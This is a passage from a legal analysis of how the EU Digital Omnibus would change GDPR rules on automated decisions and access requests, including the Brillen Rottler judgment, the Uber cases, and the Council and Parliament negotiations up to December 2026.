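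She could still ask for one under Article 15. The Commission would not amend Article 15(1)(h), and its proposal to relax the notice duties in Article 13 excludes controllers that make automated decisions covered by Article 22. But the Commission would change when a controller can refuse an access request.

### Access requests that companies call abusive

Article 12(5) of the GDPR already allows a controller to refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee, if the controller can prove that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Commission would add that a request for access is excessive if the person abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The controller would need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the request is excessive.

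In its recital, the Commission justifies the lighter burden by noting that a controller has no access to a requester's motives and can prove them only to a reasonable level. The recital gives examples few people would defend, such as provoking a refusal in order to demand compensation, or offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. But it also describes overly broad and undifferentiated requests as excessive, and a customer who does not know why a program refused her may have to ask for everything.

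The CJEU has since shown that controllers can refuse many abusive requests under the existing law. An Austrian resident subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and sent it an access request 13 days later. Brillen Rottler refused, citing reports, blog articles and lawyers' newsletters as evidence that he regularly signed up for newsletters, asked for his data and then claimed compensation. He insisted his request was genuine and claimed at least €1,000.

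According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release of 19 March, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), even a first access request can be excessive if the controller shows that the person meant to create the conditions for a claim artificially, rather than to learn about the processing and check that it was lawful. A court has to consider all the circumstances, including whether the person had to provide the data, why they did so, how soon afterwards they asked for access, and how they behaved. Many similar requests followed by claims against other companies can count as evidence.

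Inside Privacy's *EU Court Defines Limits to the GDPR Right of Access* points out that the question is therefore about the quality of requests as well as their number. The Court also held that someone wrongly refused access can be entitled to compensation if they prove actual damage and did not mainly cause it themselves. It left the local court in Arnsberg to decide whether the optician had been right.

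Under this test, the bank could hardly call our customer's request abusive. She had to provide her data to apply for the loan, she asked for access because the bank had refused her, and she wants to check whether the refusal was correct. Her request would not become abusive if she also planned to sue. MediaLaws' *Can the right of access be abused?* argues that *Brillen Rottler* must be read together with the Court's earlier case law, including *FT v DW*, which concerned a patient's dental records.

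The Commission's wording would make her position less secure. She could argue that contesting an automated decision is a way of protecting her data, since the GDPR gives her that right and the CJEU has said that access exists largely to support it. That argument should succeed. But if she told the bank that she suspected sex discrimination, the bank could say that she was pursuing an equality claim rather than protecting her data, and she might have to go to court before she learned anything. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU derived the duty to explain from the right of access, so limits on access can weaken that duty even if Article 22(3) stays the same.

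Drivers who want their data to prove that they are employees have more to lose, because a company could easily describe that as a purpose other than data protection. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, in a study for the European Trade Union Institute, applied the proposed amendments to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. They concluded that workers might have to write more specific requests, challenge refusals or hire a lawyer to get information their employer already had. AK Europa (2026), which represents the Austrian Chamber of Labour in Brussels, also opposes limiting access requests to data protection purposes.

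The study also argued that Uber could have defended the deactivations more easily under the proposed amendment, because it could have called automated fraud detection necessary for its contracts with drivers even if employees could have done the work. A valid contract exception would not have changed the reason the three drivers won in Amsterdam, which was that Uber had not shown meaningful human review. It would have helped Uber more against the Dutch authority's fine of nearly €825 million, since the authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition on automated decisions itself.

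### What the Council kept and what it moved

The Council began to undo much of the proposal within three months. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text that dropped the new structure of Article 22. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, confirmed that the presidency wanted to preserve "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions", as several governments had demanded.

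The presidency kept the Commission's idea about contracts. According to the note, recital 38 would clarify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to make it. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft of 21 May, adds that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should use the least intrusive one. A bank, for example, would then have to compare its automated options with each other, but would not have to consider having a loan officer decide instead.

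The legislators would put a disputed point in a recital, as they did with the right to explanation, but this recital would help companies. The May draft makes "necessary" harder for a court to interpret, because the article would now require the automated "processing" to be necessary instead of the decision. A customer could cite the article to argue that processing is not necessary if an employee could do the job, and the bank could cite the recital in response.

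On access requests, the presidency replaced the Commission's test of purpose with an "abusive intention" that the controller must demonstrate, which is close to *Brillen Rottler*. Our customer would be much safer under that text. But the draft recital could still cause trouble because one of its examples of abuse is a request made with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A company already facing a lawsuit might say this of any request for evidence. The example should cover only attempts to disrupt a case, since evidence that helps one side does not harm the procedure.

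### Reactions and the state of the negotiations

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. Their best-known objection was to the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as warning that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The narrower definition could also affect explanations, because Article 15 gives people access only to data that count as personal for the company they ask. The Council's presidency said it had considered the joint opinion when preparing its April text, and the member states kept the existing definition.

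Business groups were disappointed with the Council. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, published in June, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) complained that the simplification had disappeared and that companies would face more uncertainty and depend more on non-binding guidance. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected that what remained of the reforms had largely moved into recitals and guidance from the EDPB, whose mandate would grow. Recital 38 supports this objection. The Commission's article would give a bank more certainty than the Council's before it automates its lending.

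Article 22 does not seem to have been the main obstacle in the Council. When the governments' representatives discussed the proposal on 8 June, they gave guidance mainly on trade secrets under the EU's Data Act, cookie consent signals and cyber incident reporting, according to a draft mandate by the Council of the EU. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reports that they then took the planned vote off the agenda and left the matter to the incoming Irish presidency. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026).

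Parliament has no position yet, and the three institutions cannot begin their joint negotiations without one. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and privacy. The data protection association noyb has analysed them, and its *Ranking* examines which members are defending people's privacy. On the scoreboard in GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, has 248 amendments that would lower protection and 24 that would raise it. The Greens have eight that would lower it and 25 that would raise it. These are a campaign's own ratings and cover the whole proposal, so they show how divided Parliament is but not how it would vote on Article 22.

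In early December 2026, Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported that Parliament's negotiations had paused because of disagreements within the EPP, while Nordic business organisations were promoting seven amendments of their own. The 2016 wording of Articles 12 and 22 remains in force for now, so a bank that uses software to refuse a loan still has to justify its use of the contract exception under that wording.
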